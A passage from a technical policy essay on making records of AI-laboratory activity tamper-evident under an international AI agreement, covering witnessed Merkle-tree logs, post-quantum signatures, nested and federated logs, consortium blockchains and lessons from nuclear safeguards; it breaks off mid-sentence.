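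A day later, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms either, and that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

Sharing the news this way would be a serious problem under an AI agreement. Two American companies and their government knew of the weaknesses before the public did, and a close ally was told in secret. If State A learned first that the witnesses' signature algorithm was weak, it might be able to forge State B's cosignatures while State B still relied on them. Negotiators could require states to disclose such discoveries, but intelligence services would have a strong motive to ignore the requirement.

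Using two algorithms based on different mathematics offers more protection, because a forger has to break both. Recent research on the newer algorithms is another reason to use two. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in production use. On 30 November, the company published a new method of attacking lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA, which C2SP recommends for witnesses.

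The lattice attack is nowhere near practical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, even against ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. But they expect the attack to improve, and they recommend continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, choosing the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different foundations, and making every scheme easy to replace.

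All of this would be practical for an AI log. The strongest version of ML-DSA has signatures of 4,627 bytes. SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, depends only on hash functions, and its smallest signatures are 7,856 bytes. If the laboratory and ten witnesses signed every hourly checkpoint with both, the signatures would total about 1.2 gigabytes a year.

Equipment inside the data centre is harder to change. The NSA warns that keys and algorithms built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. This applies to a network tap that both sides have sealed and tested. The parties should install taps with enough memory and processing power for larger signatures, and agree in advance how the taps will be opened and re-examined.

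### What a broken signature algorithm would undo

Suppose that by 2032 anyone can work out the laboratory's old private key from its public key. The old key's signature on a new checkpoint then no longer proves that the laboratory signed it. The same is true of a conflicting checkpoint dated 2028 that first appears in 2033, because its holder could have forged and backdated it.

The hashes would still work. If they link a record from 2028 to the root that State B, the agency and a neutral state all saved that year, nobody has changed the record since. The old signature no longer proves that the root came from the laboratory, so the case depends on the matching copies. State A could call a copy held only by State B a forgery, but it could hardly dismiss a root that one of its own allies had also saved.

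Renewed timestamps would preserve the value of the signature too. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed the basic method in 1992, which is to timestamp a document again, together with its old timestamp, before the old method fails. For an AI log, it could work like this:

1. In January 2031 the parties collect the 26,280 hourly checkpoints from the past three years, with all their signatures and cosignatures.
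2. They hash everything into a new Merkle tree.
3. The witnesses sign and date the root with a newer algorithm.

In 2033, a tribunal can check a 2028 checkpoint using a proof containing at most 15 hashes and the witnesses' signatures from 2031. These show that the laboratory's signature already existed in 2031, when nobody could forge it, so the tribunal can accept it as genuine. Each later renewal would cover the earlier ones.

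The method fails if someone secretly broke the old algorithm before the renewal. The parties should therefore renew every year, without waiting for evidence that the algorithm has been broken, so that only checkpoints made since the last renewal would be at risk.

Replacing a hash function would take more work than replacing a signing key. Signing the old roots again would not be enough, because once the function was weak, a forger might be able to find a different record that produced the same root. The laboratory would have to hash the original records again with a stronger function while the old one was still sound. In the most wasteful case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, that means rereading 1,260 petabytes for each year of traffic, with inspectors checking samples. The laboratory would also need State A's cooperation, because the records are on its soil.

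### Merkle Tree Certificates and post-quantum signatures

Websites cannot absorb larger signatures as easily as an AI log can. Every secure connection carries several signatures, and post-quantum ones are much bigger, as figures from Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, show:

| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
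|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 256 | 256 |
| P-256 | 64 | 64 |
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 |

With ML-DSA-44, the signature on a website's certificate and the promises from two logs would add 7,260 bytes to a connection. DeBlasio calculates that entries in certificate logs would become 8.3 times as large.

Today a certificate authority signs each certificate and then sends it to a log. Benjamin and colleagues propose Merkle Tree Certificates, in which the authority first enters certificates in its own log and then signs a checkpoint, so one signature covers every certificate in the tree. Log entries contain the hash of a website's public key instead of the key itself.

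Other parties then sign as well. Like a witness, a cosigner checks that the log has only grown. A mirror is a cosigner that also keeps a copy of the entries, so anyone looking for false certificates can search that copy without relying on the authority. The website's certificate consists of its entry, an inclusion proof and the cosignatures. A browser that has recently downloaded trusted hashes from the log can skip the signatures and check only the inclusion proof.

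Google plans for Chrome to require two signatures, one from the certificate authority and one from a mirror run by a different organisation, according to DeBlasio (2026) in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*. It is already running an experiment with the internet company Cloudflare. According to *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026), Google plans to invite established log operators to issue the new certificates in early 2027 and other authorities in the third quarter. Clements (2026) announced in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome will not accept keys from the testing phase for production use. An AI agreement should copy this rule, since engineers tend to handle test keys less carefully.

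The laboratory's log already has this structure, with one signature covering many entries, and whoever stores its full set of hashes could serve as a mirror. Rivals would need more than one mirror, because a friendly state could run a single mirror and sign two conflicting histories. The web design also lets operators delete entries long after certificates expire, but under an AI agreement those old entries might be needed as evidence.

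### When a government, a state or the treaty ends

A new government normally inherits the state's treaties, and the laboratory's log key need not change. The state's witness is more vulnerable, because after a coup two governments might each present a new witness key, and each bloc might recognise a different one. The other witnesses should suspend that state's vote until a quorum of them accepts one key.

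If a state breaks up, its successors have to agree on who takes over its duties. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, five months after signing the START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. The four republics where the Soviet weapons were based (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine) took on the Soviet obligations in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, but START did not enter into force until December 1994. An AI agreement could avoid such a gap by assigning each data centre to the successor state where it is located. The laboratory would keep issuing checkpoints in the meantime and record the new host state in its log.

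Changes in membership also upset the quorum. In the earlier example, ten witnesses with a quorum of seven were safe against blocs of three:

- If one of State A's allies split into two loyal states with a vote each, State A's bloc would have four of eleven votes and could help the laboratory fork the log. Successors should therefore share one vote until the parties set a new quorum.
- If a neutral state withdrew, a fork would still be impossible with a quorum of seven out of nine, but either bloc could stop the log by refusing to sign.

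Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawing from a treaty does not cancel obligations already created by carrying it out, unless the parties agree otherwise. If State A left in June, State B could still hold it responsible for a forbidden training run in March. The agreement should require a final checkpoint on the day a state leaves and require that state to keep its records for a fixed number of years afterwards. State A might still destroy its records, and State B's checkpoints could not replace them.

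If the whole treaty lapsed, the agency's archive would need a new home. The United Nations faced this problem in June 2007, when the Security Council closed its weapons inspectorate for Iraq. The Council asked the secretary-general to make arrangements for the archives and to keep strict control of any information that could help someone build weapons. Checkpoints contain no such information, so every former party could keep a full set, and a neutral archive could take any sealed records.

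To use a checkpoint from 2028 in 2045, a tribunal would need a register of who held which key in 2028 and an unbroken series of renewed timestamps. If the treaty lapsed, nobody would have a duty to continue the renewals. At least two rival states should therefore agree in advance to sign them together, since State A could dispute a series that State B had signed alone. The laboratory's signed checkpoints for one data centre would total about 440 megabytes over 20 years, so the states could continue the renewals even if they agreed on little else.

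## Combining laboratory, national and international logs

An agreement could cover hundreds of laboratories, and a small state might not want to follow a separate log for each. State A might not want foreign witnesses to deal directly with its companies. Nesting the logs would meet both concerns. Each laboratory's hourly checkpoint becomes an entry in a national log, which State A's regulator runs. The national log's checkpoint becomes an entry in an international log, which the agency runs and the witness states cosign. However, a valid international checkpoint guarantees little about the logs beneath it.

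### One record and three inclusion proofs

Suppose ten states have 50 laboratories each, and every log issues a checkpoint once an hour. After a year, the logs have these sizes:

| Log | What one entry contains | Entries | Hashes in an inclusion proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The hash of one record | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| National | One laboratory's checkpoint for one hour | 438,000 | 19 |
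| International | One state's checkpoint for one hour | 87,600 | 17 |

An inspector can check a record from the laboratory against an international checkpoint that State B has saved:

1. The inspector hashes the record, combines it with the first 20 hashes and compares the result with the root in the laboratory's checkpoint.
2. The inspector hashes that checkpoint, combines it with the next 19 hashes and compares the result with the root in State A's national checkpoint.
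3. The inspector hashes the national checkpoint, combines it with the last 17 hashes and compares the result with the root that State B saved.

The 56 hashes take up 1,792 bytes. The laboratory's and State A's checkpoints, with post-quantum signatures, bring the total to just under seven kilobytes. If the laboratory logged every packet separately, the first proof would grow to 53 hashes, and the total number of hashes would rise from 56 to 89.

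The Estonian company Guardtime has run a timestamping service on similar lines. *Keyless Signatures' Infrastructure* (Buldas, Kroonmaa and Laanoja, 2013) describes it after five years of operation. Every second, four layers of servers combine the hashes of customers' documents into a new tree, whose 50 levels have room for about 10¹⁵ documents. Because each tree covers only one second, a proof shows when a document existed and which server received it. State B wants to know whether the laboratory's records today extend those from yesterday, which Guardtime's service doesn't need to show for its customers.

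### What the top checkpoint leaves open

Suppose the laboratory rewrites entry 3 of its log between nine and ten o'clock. The national log records the laboratory's nine o'clock and ten o'clock checkpoints as separate entries. These checkpoints contradict each other, but the national log's consistency proof is still valid because that log has only grown. The international log's proof is valid too. The national log now permanently contains evidence of the rewrite, but nobody will find it without asking the laboratory for a consistency proof between the two checkpoints.

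State A's regulator could also leave out a laboratory, because a tree built from 49 laboratories' checkpoints is as valid as one built from 50.

If the laboratory forks its log by signing two versions of its ten o'clock checkpoint, the regulator can enter one or both in the national log. If the regulator enters only one, a reader who insists on all three inclusion proofs will reject the other. But if it enters both, far apart among the 438,000 entries, State B and the agency could hold different histories of the same hour, each with three valid inclusion proofs leading to the same international root.

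### Checks between the levels

Giving each laboratory a fixed place in the tree would deal with omissions and double entries. The parties would number the laboratories in a register that they all hold. Every hour, the regulator would build a small tree with 64 places, put laboratory 17's checkpoint in place 17, and add the root of the small tree to the national log. The small tree for the thousandth hour would have to be the log's thousandth entry. If laboratory 17 sent nothing, the regulator would put a signed notice in place 17. The agency could do the same with 16 places for the ten states. Guardtime reserves a place in its tree for each server, but using reserved places to detect missing laboratories is an extrapolation from that design.

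A reader can tell an entry's place from the order in which the hashes are joined, and so would reject a checkpoint from laboratory 17 found in place 51. The regulator could not enter two versions for the same hour, because there would be only one place for them. This arrangement would add two hashes to the combined proof, for a total of 58.

A proof about laboratory 17 does not show whether place 18 is empty, so someone still has to check every place. The regulator should therefore send the agency all 50 checkpoints or notices each hour. The agency can then rebuild the small tree and compare its root with the one in the national log.

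Consistency proofs are also necessary at every level. The regulator could check the laboratories' proofs, but it could also skip the check to protect a laboratory, so someone outside State A has to repeat it. With 500 laboratories, ten national logs and one international log, there would be 511 proofs to check each hour. At the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for witnesses, this would take about three milliseconds.

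The register covers only what states declare. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with undeclared material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board in June, called additional protocols "indispensable" for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities. These protocols give inspectors more information and wider access than the basic agreements. The IAEA had reached its broader conclusion, which covers both declared and undeclared material, for 75 states. It was still evaluating another 63 that had both kinds of agreement in force.

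### Delays at three levels

Each level adds a delay. If all the logs sign hourly but at unrelated times, a record could wait almost an hour for the laboratory's checkpoint, another hour for the national one and a third for the international one. The average total wait would be an hour and a half, because a request that arrives at a random moment waits half a round at each server, as Buldas and colleagues note. They cut the delay by starting each layer's round slightly after the one below. If the laboratory signed on the hour, the regulator at five past and the agency at ten past, the longest wait would be 70 minutes.

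Legal deadlines can add up in the same way. If each level had its own 24-hour publication deadline, a record could take three days to reach the agency without anyone breaking a rule. A single 24-hour deadline should instead cover the whole route, and signed receipts at each handover should show where a late checkpoint was held up.

Faults also add up across levels. If each of three levels works 99% of the time and they fail independently, the whole chain works about 97% of the time, so it loses about 260 hours a year, compared with 88 for a single level. Guardtime runs several servers in parallel at every point in its network. Two servers that are each available 99% of the time and fail independently give 99.99% availability together. A national log could likewise use two signing machines, with a lock like Sunlight's.

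### Federated logs and the SCITT standard

In a federation, separate logs accept one another's receipts with no top level above them, and each reader decides which logs to trust. The SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) standard from March 2026 supplies most of the parts. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) set it out in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, mainly for statements about software, such as lists of components and test results.

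Under SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs a log. The service checks the signature and applies its own admission rules, which it must publish in the log. It then adds the statement and returns a receipt, a signed inclusion proof that anyone with the service's public key can check offline. The issuer can register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts to it.

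In a federation, the laboratory could register each checkpoint with State A's service, State B's and a neutral state's. If State A's service closed, the other two would keep running, whereas in a nested system all 50 laboratories would be cut off from the international log. But a federation has no single root that every state can save, and no list of everything it should contain.

A federation does not by itself prevent forks. SCITT requires a service to check who signed a statement, but not whether a new checkpoint extends the last one. The laboratory could therefore register one history with State A's service and another with State B's, and both receipts would be genuine. Services can adopt stricter rules, so the parties could require each one to check a consistency proof before registering a checkpoint. The services would then act as witnesses, and readers would need receipts from a quorum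 of them. The laboratory could also register only some of its checkpoints. Birkholz and colleagues warn of this and advise readers not to accept statements without a receipt from a service they trust.

Existing advice on stolen signing keys allows a service to roll its log back to a point before the theft and issue new receipts from there. This would be risky between rivals, because State A could falsely report a theft to remove weeks of checkpoints from its own log. An AI agreement should forbid rollbacks past any checkpoint that has become final.

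The parties could use SCITT for nesting too, because a receipt is a signed statement that another service can register. State A's regulator could issue receipts to its laboratories, and the agency could log those receipts. The draft format by Birkholz and colleagues for AI agents' records uses a signing method chosen to work with SCITT services, so the same software might handle everything from single records to international checkpoints.

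### How far the IAEA relies on other inspectors

Nuclear safeguards have had national, regional and international levels for decades. According to the IAEA, the committee that designed the standard safeguards agreements in 1970 wanted a national organisation in each state to do as much of the groundwork for international inspection as possible. Each state therefore has to keep its own accounts of nuclear material.

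Argentina and Brazil, former nuclear rivals, added a regional level, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Under the IAEA's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), plant operators keep records, the two governments report to ABACC, and ABACC keeps central accounts and reports to the IAEA every month. ABACC also gives the IAEA its inspection reports, which the IAEA takes into account when planning its own visits. Twice a year, the IAEA sends ABACC a statement of how much material the books should show, so both can spot discrepancies.

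The same agreement calls for each body to reach "its own independent conclusions". The IAEA can read the operators' records, measure the material itself and use its own instruments. If it finds ABACC's information inadequate, it can seek a special inspection, although access to additional places normally requires the consent of ABACC and the state concerned. This independence matters because other countries have no say in ABACC, and two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA would also have to defend a finding internationally because, according to the American nuclear-threat organisation NTI, the IAEA would refer non-compliance by either country to the UN Security Council.

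In the European Union, nuclear operators declare their material directly to the European Commission, which verifies it under the Euratom Treaty. The European Commission (2025) updated the rules for these declarations in July 2025. An AI agreement could likewise have laboratories report directly to a regional body, so that no national regulator could filter their checkpoints.

The IAEA and Euratom duplicated each other's work for years. Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two IAEA officials, report in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom's member states in 1990. Euratom probably took at least as many, although about 300 would have been enough for both. In 1992 the two bodies agreed on the principle of "one job, one person", under which one inspector does a task and quality checks let both bodies rely on the result. The IAEA's director general, Hans Blix,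 said its members would accept a genuine partnership but not delegation. The IAEA's inspection effort fell from about 3,000 person-days a year to about 1,200, partly because two large plants had closed.

Sharing work made sense because inspectors' time is expensive. Checking a consistency proof takes almost no effort, so an AI agency has no reason to leave that check to State A's regulator. The agency could save far more by sharing visits, reruns of computations and reviews of confidential records, as long as it repeated the work itself in some randomly chosen cases.

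Nuclear accounting also has a test of completeness that AI logs lack. Inspectors compare the quantity of material in the books with the quantity present and call the difference "material unaccounted for". The nearest equivalent for AI would be chip time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available each day. If the logged jobs and recorded idle time came to two million, the laboratory would have to explain the other 400,000. This check is extrapolated from nuclear accounting, and it would need a trusted count of the chips and a power meter to test claims that chips were idle.

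### A national log or direct witnessing

One of State A's two arguments for putting a national log between its laboratories and foreign witnesses is confidentiality. Each checkpoint gives the number of entries in the log, so a witness that received one every hour could work out how busy the laboratory was. A national log would hide these figures from other states, though the agency would still see them if it checked every laboratory.

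The laboratory could hide how busy it is more simply by collecting each hour's records in a small tree and entering only the root in its log. The log would then grow by one entry an hour regardless of activity. Guardtime's servers send a constant amount of traffic for a similar reason. For a log of a million records spread evenly over a year, grouping records by hour would add about one hash to each inclusion proof.

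The other argument is sovereignty. Governments usually prefer to deal with each other rather than let a rival deal directly with their companies, and State A's regulator would want to learn of a problem before State B did. Both wishes are reasonable, but a regulator that receives the checkpoints first can also delay them, omit them or choose which fork to pass on.

Storage is not a good reason to avoid direct witnessing, because a year of cosignatures would fit on an ordinary hard drive. If ten states cosigned every checkpoint from 500 laboratories, the cosignatures would take up about 105 gigabytes a year, compared with 210 megabytes for the international log alone.

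The best arrangement is probably for each laboratory to send its checkpoints to the regulator and the outside witnesses at the same time. State A would keep its national log and its authority over the laboratory, but could not decide what the witnesses saw. A small state could save one international checkpoint an hour and rely on the witnesses to check the national and laboratory logs.

If State A refused foreign witnesses, the agency should at least receive every laboratory's checkpoint and check its consistency. State B would then depend on the agency's honesty for everything below the national log, so it should ask for the right to choose laboratories at random and verify their checkpoints and proofs itself.

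## Shared blockchains compared with witnessed logs

A consortium blockchain has no single operator, unlike each log in a nested or federated system, which is run by a laboratory, a regulator or the agency. Its members are known organisations, in this case the ten states, and each runs a server with a full copy of the record. The members vote on every addition so that all the copies contain the same entries in the same order. Entries go into blocks, each containing the hash of the previous block. *Exploring Distributed Ledger Technology for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation* (Persi Paoli and Vestergaard, 2021) calls such systems permissioned, because members need permission to join, whereas anyone can join Bitcoin.

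### One round of voting

A consortium blockchain has to keep working when some members lie, for example by sending different votes to different members. Computer scientists call such lying a Byzantine fault, and a voting procedure that withstands it Byzantine fault-tolerant.

Suppose the agreement allows 20 challenge inspections a year in total, and 19 have taken place. At noon State B asks to inspect the laboratory, and State A asks to inspect a data centre in State B. In a standard design, the members decide who gets the last inspection like this:

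1. State A and State B each sign a request and send it to all ten servers.
2. One server leads the round, this time a neutral state's. It puts both requests into block 500, with State B's first, signs the block and sends it to the other nine.
3. Each server checks the signatures and makes sure that the leader has not already sent it a different block 500. It then sends a signed first vote to all the others. The leader's proposal counts as its own first vote.
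4. Once a server has seven matching first votes, it sends everyone a second vote.
5. Once a server has seven matching second votes, it adds block 500 to its copy for good. State B gets the inspection, and every server rejects State A's request because none is left.

Ten witnesses also need a quorum of seven, and it works the same way. An honest server casts only one first vote for block 500 in each round. If at most three of the ten servers are dishonest, any two groups of seven share at least one honest server, so two versions of the block cannot both get seven first votes in the same round.

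The second vote matters if the leader fails halfway and the members replace it. The new leader must not propose a different block 500 if any server has already accepted the old one. If a block has received seven second votes, at least four honest servers hold its seven first votes. The new leader has to collect reports from seven servers, which will include at least one of those four.

Voting produces a single order, but that order may be unfair. If an ally of State A had led the round, it could have put State A's request first. The parties could reduce this advantage by drawing lots to order requests that arrive in the same hour.

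### Witnesses check but do not choose

Under witnessing, only the laboratory writes to the log. Sending a checkpoint to ten witnesses and getting their replies takes 20 messages. A round of voting among ten blockchain servers takes 180 messages, with nine for the leader's proposal, 81 for the first votes and 90 for the second votes.

Witnesses need fewer messages because they do not settle disputes. If the laboratory sends one ten o'clock checkpoint to five witnesses and a different one to the other five, neither gets the required seven cosignatures. No witness can then sign the other checkpoint, because it does not extend the one the witness has already signed. The log is stuck until the parties step in, whereas the members of a blockchain would replace a leader that did this and settle on one version. This is a small loss for a laboratory's log, because an honest laboratory with working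 software never sends two versions, and a laboratory that does send two has given State B the evidence of a fork.

### Which records need a vote

Spending the same money twice in a digital payment system is much like forking a log. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proved that, if each account has one owner, a system can prevent this without everyone agreeing on the order of all payments, which many developers had assumed was necessary. The owner decides the order of its own payments, and everyone else only checks that the account holds enough money. A dishonest owner may become unable to pay, but this does not stop honest owners from paying.

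Shared accounts are harder. Suppose three people share an account that holds 6 coins. Ana tries to withdraw 5, Ben tries to withdraw 4 and Carl tries to withdraw 3. Any two of these withdrawals total at least 7, so only one can succeed, and the remaining balance of 1, 2 or 3 coins shows who succeeded. The three could therefore settle any question by adopting that person's proposal. This means that building a reliable shared account for three owners is at least as hard as getting three people to agree. Guerraoui and colleagues show that an account with *k* owners needs agreement among those *k*, but not among everyone else.

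Applying this to AI is an extrapolation, but the laboratory's log closely resembles an account with one owner. The laboratory decides the order of its entries, and ten states have no reason to vote on whether entry 5 came before entry 6. Records that several states write to vary:

- A register of data centres needs no vote if each state lists only its own.
- A register of chip transfers needs none if each chip has one registered owner, who alone can sign it over to a buyer. The buyer should wait for a quorum of cosignatures, because a seller with a forked log could sell the same chip twice.
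- A shared quota of inspections needs a vote, or an agency that decides who came first.
- A blacklist may need one too. Cachin, Lehnherr and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Number of Untraceable Cryptocurrencies*, cite a finding that lists of permitted items need no coordination, while lists of banned ones need agreement among those who check them. If the parties ban a chip buyer at noon, two inspectors may disagree about a sale at noon unless they agree which came first.

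Even a shared quota rarely needs a full vote. *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh and Kuznetsov, 2022) describes a payment system whose users vote only if withdrawals from a shared account might exceed its balance. Similarly, if 15 inspections remain and two states each request one, the order of the requests doesn't matter.

### What the pilots tested

Most of the experiments have been in nuclear safeguards. The Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, developed SLAFKA with Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, and the University of New South Wales, and launched it in March 2020. Finland was building a repository for spent fuel more than 400 metres underground. Inspectors cannot examine the fuel once it is buried there, so Finland needed records that would stay reliable for a century.

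SLAFKA used Hyperledger Fabric, a common framework for permissioned blockchains. Its six fictional members were two power companies, a repository, and national, regional and world regulators. When one company shipped a batch of fuel, the recipient could accept it but not change its recorded contents, so the two sides' records matched automatically. Regulators could see changes as operators entered them, instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report.

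The SLAFKA prototype showed that a blockchain could handle the forms and permissions of nuclear accounting. It did not test agreement between members, because only the server that proposed a transaction confirmed that it was valid. It also had no set security requirements and covered a single state. The program that answered users' queries enforced the access rules, but the servers kept copies of the ledger. A rival state with its own server could probably bypass such rules by reading the copy on its own disk, so a real system would need encryption or the privacy features that SLAFKA left out.

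*Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum* (Pattengale and Farley, 2019) describes a private version of Ethereum built at Sandia to track the steel cylinders that carry uranium between plants. Pattengale and Farley tested it with 75,000 simulated shipments and receipts from 11 facilities, about six months' worth, which it handled easily. But their test program waited for the network to confirm each event before sending the next, so two facilities never tried to write at the same time. They acknowledge that an ordinary database could perform the same functions, and think the main benefit is that a facility would find it harder to alter shared records to hide a missing cylinder. They left confidentiality for later work.

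*Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019) describes work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory on another prototype, for matching reports of shipments and receipts. Persi Paoli and Vestergaard report that the IAEA's software could match 95% of domestic reports but only 25% of those on foreign transfers, so staff had to match the rest by hand. A register of AI chips would have similar mismatches, and two companies could find them early by comparing signed entries, with or without a blockchain.

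The Stimson Center's later project, MATCH, dealt with trade in chemicals. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their trade in certain chemicals, and *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) reports that exporters' and importers' figures disagreed for 75% of declared transfers in 2023. Common causes include misplaced decimal points and companies that fail to recognise a listed chemical in a mixture. The first MATCH prototype, with five fictional states, ran on a consortium blockchain. The second covered 49 chemicals and replaced the blockchain with a log built on Merkle trees, which is closer to the design of certificate logs.

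Twelve national authorities, the convention's international secretariat and three other organisations spent 362 hours testing MATCH 2.0. In the project's demonstrations, officials asked who would pay and worried about confidentiality. Some feared "verification creep", in which regulators would gradually see individual sales that the convention does not require companies to report. Vestergaard and colleagues write that the new log handles hundreds of transactions a second, compared with tens for a blockchain. This comparison needs an independent test because three of the paper's authors worked for the companies that developed the platform, according to the editor's note on *MATCH 2.0*. The comparison also fits public blockchains better than consortium ones, which can be much faster.

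None of these systems can correct a lie entered into the record. According to the SLAFKA paper, bad data on a blockchain is still bad data, and inspectors are expected to keep checking the physical stock. MATCH is not designed to detect deliberate smuggling.

### A ledger without a privileged keeper

The best argument for a blockchain is political. *Exploring the Application of Shared Ledger Technology to Safeguards* (Frazar, Winters and colleagues, 2017) points out that some states suspect the IAEA of letting politics guide its inspections, and gives this as a reason to examine shared ledgers. On a consortium blockchain, every state can hold the same copy of the record and have an equal vote, regardless of its size. States don't have to request the record from an agency, and no official can change it unnoticed.

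Lyndon Burford's policy study *The Trust Machine* makes a broader case that blockchains could help verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads. King's College London summarises it in *New report argues blockchain could help reduce nuclear risks* (2020). Burford compares what blockchains offer with what verification needs, and finds a close match. Blockchains could let states jointly manage encrypted data without a central authority, and let countries without nuclear weapons help check the record without seeing the secrets in it. The study bases its argument on this comparison rather than on testing blockchains against alternatives, and it recommends research.

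Equal status is harder to achieve in practice because someone has to admit members and issue their keys. Pattengale and Farley give that job to the IAEA. In *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs*, Hinds and Torres-Arias argue that such controls often undo a blockchain's claim to be decentralised, which is one reason they preferred a log for Sigstore. Their other objections, such as fees and the difficulty volunteer programmers would have managing keys, hardly apply to governments.

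The political argument is strongest for registers that belong to all the parties, such as the inspection quota. It is weaker for the laboratory's own log, because State B wants the laboratory alone to be answerable for that record and can already keep the same checkpoints as every other state.

### The two designs in the running example

Suppose the ten states either run a blockchain that records entries from all 500 laboratories or witness a separate log for each laboratory. Both designs need signatures from seven of the ten states.

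| | Consortium blockchain | Witnessed logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop writing? | Any four members, for all 500 laboratories at once | Only the laboratory, though four witnesses can deny its checkpoints a quorum |
| Who sees the data? | Every member stores every entry, so entries must be hashes or encrypted | Witnesses see only roots, log sizes and proofs |
| What happens if the network splits? | A side with seven members continues, and any smaller side stops | The laboratory keeps signing, and witnesses it cannot reach catch up later |
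| What does it take to run? | Ten servers that store everything and upgrade together | Ten small servers, plus storage for each log |
| What evidence does misconduct leave? | Members' signed votes, and the laboratory's signature if each entry carries one | Conflicting checkpoints with the laboratory's signature, and any cosignatures |

A network split would cause the most trouble in a crisis. If a cable fault cut off State A and two allies, the other seven could continue the blockchain, but the laboratory could not add to it. With its own log, the laboratory could keep signing checkpoints, and the three witnesses on its side could cosign them. State B could check the log's consistency once the connection returned, but would have reason to doubt the checkpoints' times, since only State A's bloc had vouched for them. If the split left five members on each side, the blockchain would stop for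 everyone. A blockchain like Sandia's, which chose blocks by a computing contest instead of a vote, would continue on both sides and later discard one side's blocks.

The volume of data also favours separate logs. In the most wasteful case for the network taps, one data centre would produce hashes far too fast for any consortium blockchain, and ten copies of those hashes would take up 2,000 petabytes a year. A blockchain could easily record hourly checkpoints from 500 laboratories, about one every seven seconds, but its members would still have to check that each laboratory's checkpoints were consistent, as witnesses do.

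A blockchain can provide good evidence against dishonest members. If two versions of block 500 each carried second votes from seven members in the same round, the signatures would show which members had voted for both. If the votes came from different rounds, investigators would also need the messages that members exchanged when they changed leaders. The parties could copy Ethereum's slashing only if states paid deposits in advance.

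### Copying checkpoints into a public blockchain

The parties could keep witnessed logs and also record hashes of their checkpoints on a public blockchain, which is called anchoring. Every hour, the agency would hash the international checkpoint and put the 32-byte result into a transaction on a network such as Ethereum. Computers around the world, most of them outside any government's control, would store the hash. State B could later show that the checkpoint existed by the time of that block, even if the agency had lost its archive or the treaty had lapsed.

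Anchoring alone does not prevent a fork, because a dishonest agency could anchor two histories in separate transactions and point each reader to only one. To prevent this, the parties would have to either agree on a single place in the blockchain with room for one checkpoint an hour, or have a program on the blockchain check each new checkpoint against the last.

The developer losfair has built something close to this, *rekor-evm*, which runs a witness for Sigstore's log on networks that operate on top of Ethereum. It aims to protect readers against split views and leaked signing keys. Readers still have to rely on someone for a trusted checkpoint of Ethereum itself.

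Each transaction also carries a fee. If the fee were one dollar, for example, anchoring the international checkpoint every hour would cost $8,760 a year, while anchoring all 500 laboratories separately would cost about $4.4 million. Whoever paid the fees would have to hold cryptocurrency, which some governments restrict.

The parties would also depend on a network they do not govern, so they could not decide when it replaced a weak signature algorithm. Hinds and Torres-Arias add that many programs reach Ethereum through a few companies' servers, and that Ethereum's developers once changed its rules after a theft known as the DAO hack. State B should therefore run its own Ethereum server, and the agreement should not make a checkpoint's validity depend on anchoring. While the witnesses are working, their cosignatures give each checkpoint an independent date. Anchoring is most valuable when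 the witnesses stop working, and even daily anchors would then limit backdating to about a day.

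## Whether checkpoints should be public

Anchoring would put a hash of each international checkpoint where anyone could read it. The parties could go further and publish every laboratory's checkpoints in full, or they could keep even the hashes private. Publication would let more people detect a forked log, but it would also reveal information about State A's AI activity to more people.

The parties can decide separately who sees the entries, the checkpoints, the cosignatures and the alarms (reports that a checkpoint is late or conflicts with another). The entries should stay private because they concern trade secrets and customers' data. Publishing cosignatures without checkpoints would be pointless, since nobody can verify a signature without the text it covers. The parties therefore still have to decide whether to publish the checkpoints and the alarms.

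### What a bare checkpoint reveals

In the C2SP format, a checkpoint has three lines, which give the log's name, the number of entries and the root. The signature shows whose key signed it. Each cosignature adds a time and the name of a witness, so a missing cosignature may suggest that a government is refusing to sign. The root hides the records, so an outsider cannot tell whether entry 6 describes medical research or customer requests. *tlog checkpoint* advises against adding further lines, because monitors cannot audit them. The parties should ban extra lines in a public log, since an operator could use them to pass messages.

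Consistency proofs reveal slightly more. When a log grows from eight entries to nine, the proof is the hash of entry 9, and outsiders could test guesses about that entry against it. The laboratory can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record before hashing it.

A spy would learn most from the number of entries. Suppose the laboratory logs about a million records a year, or 114 an hour, and publishes these figures one night:

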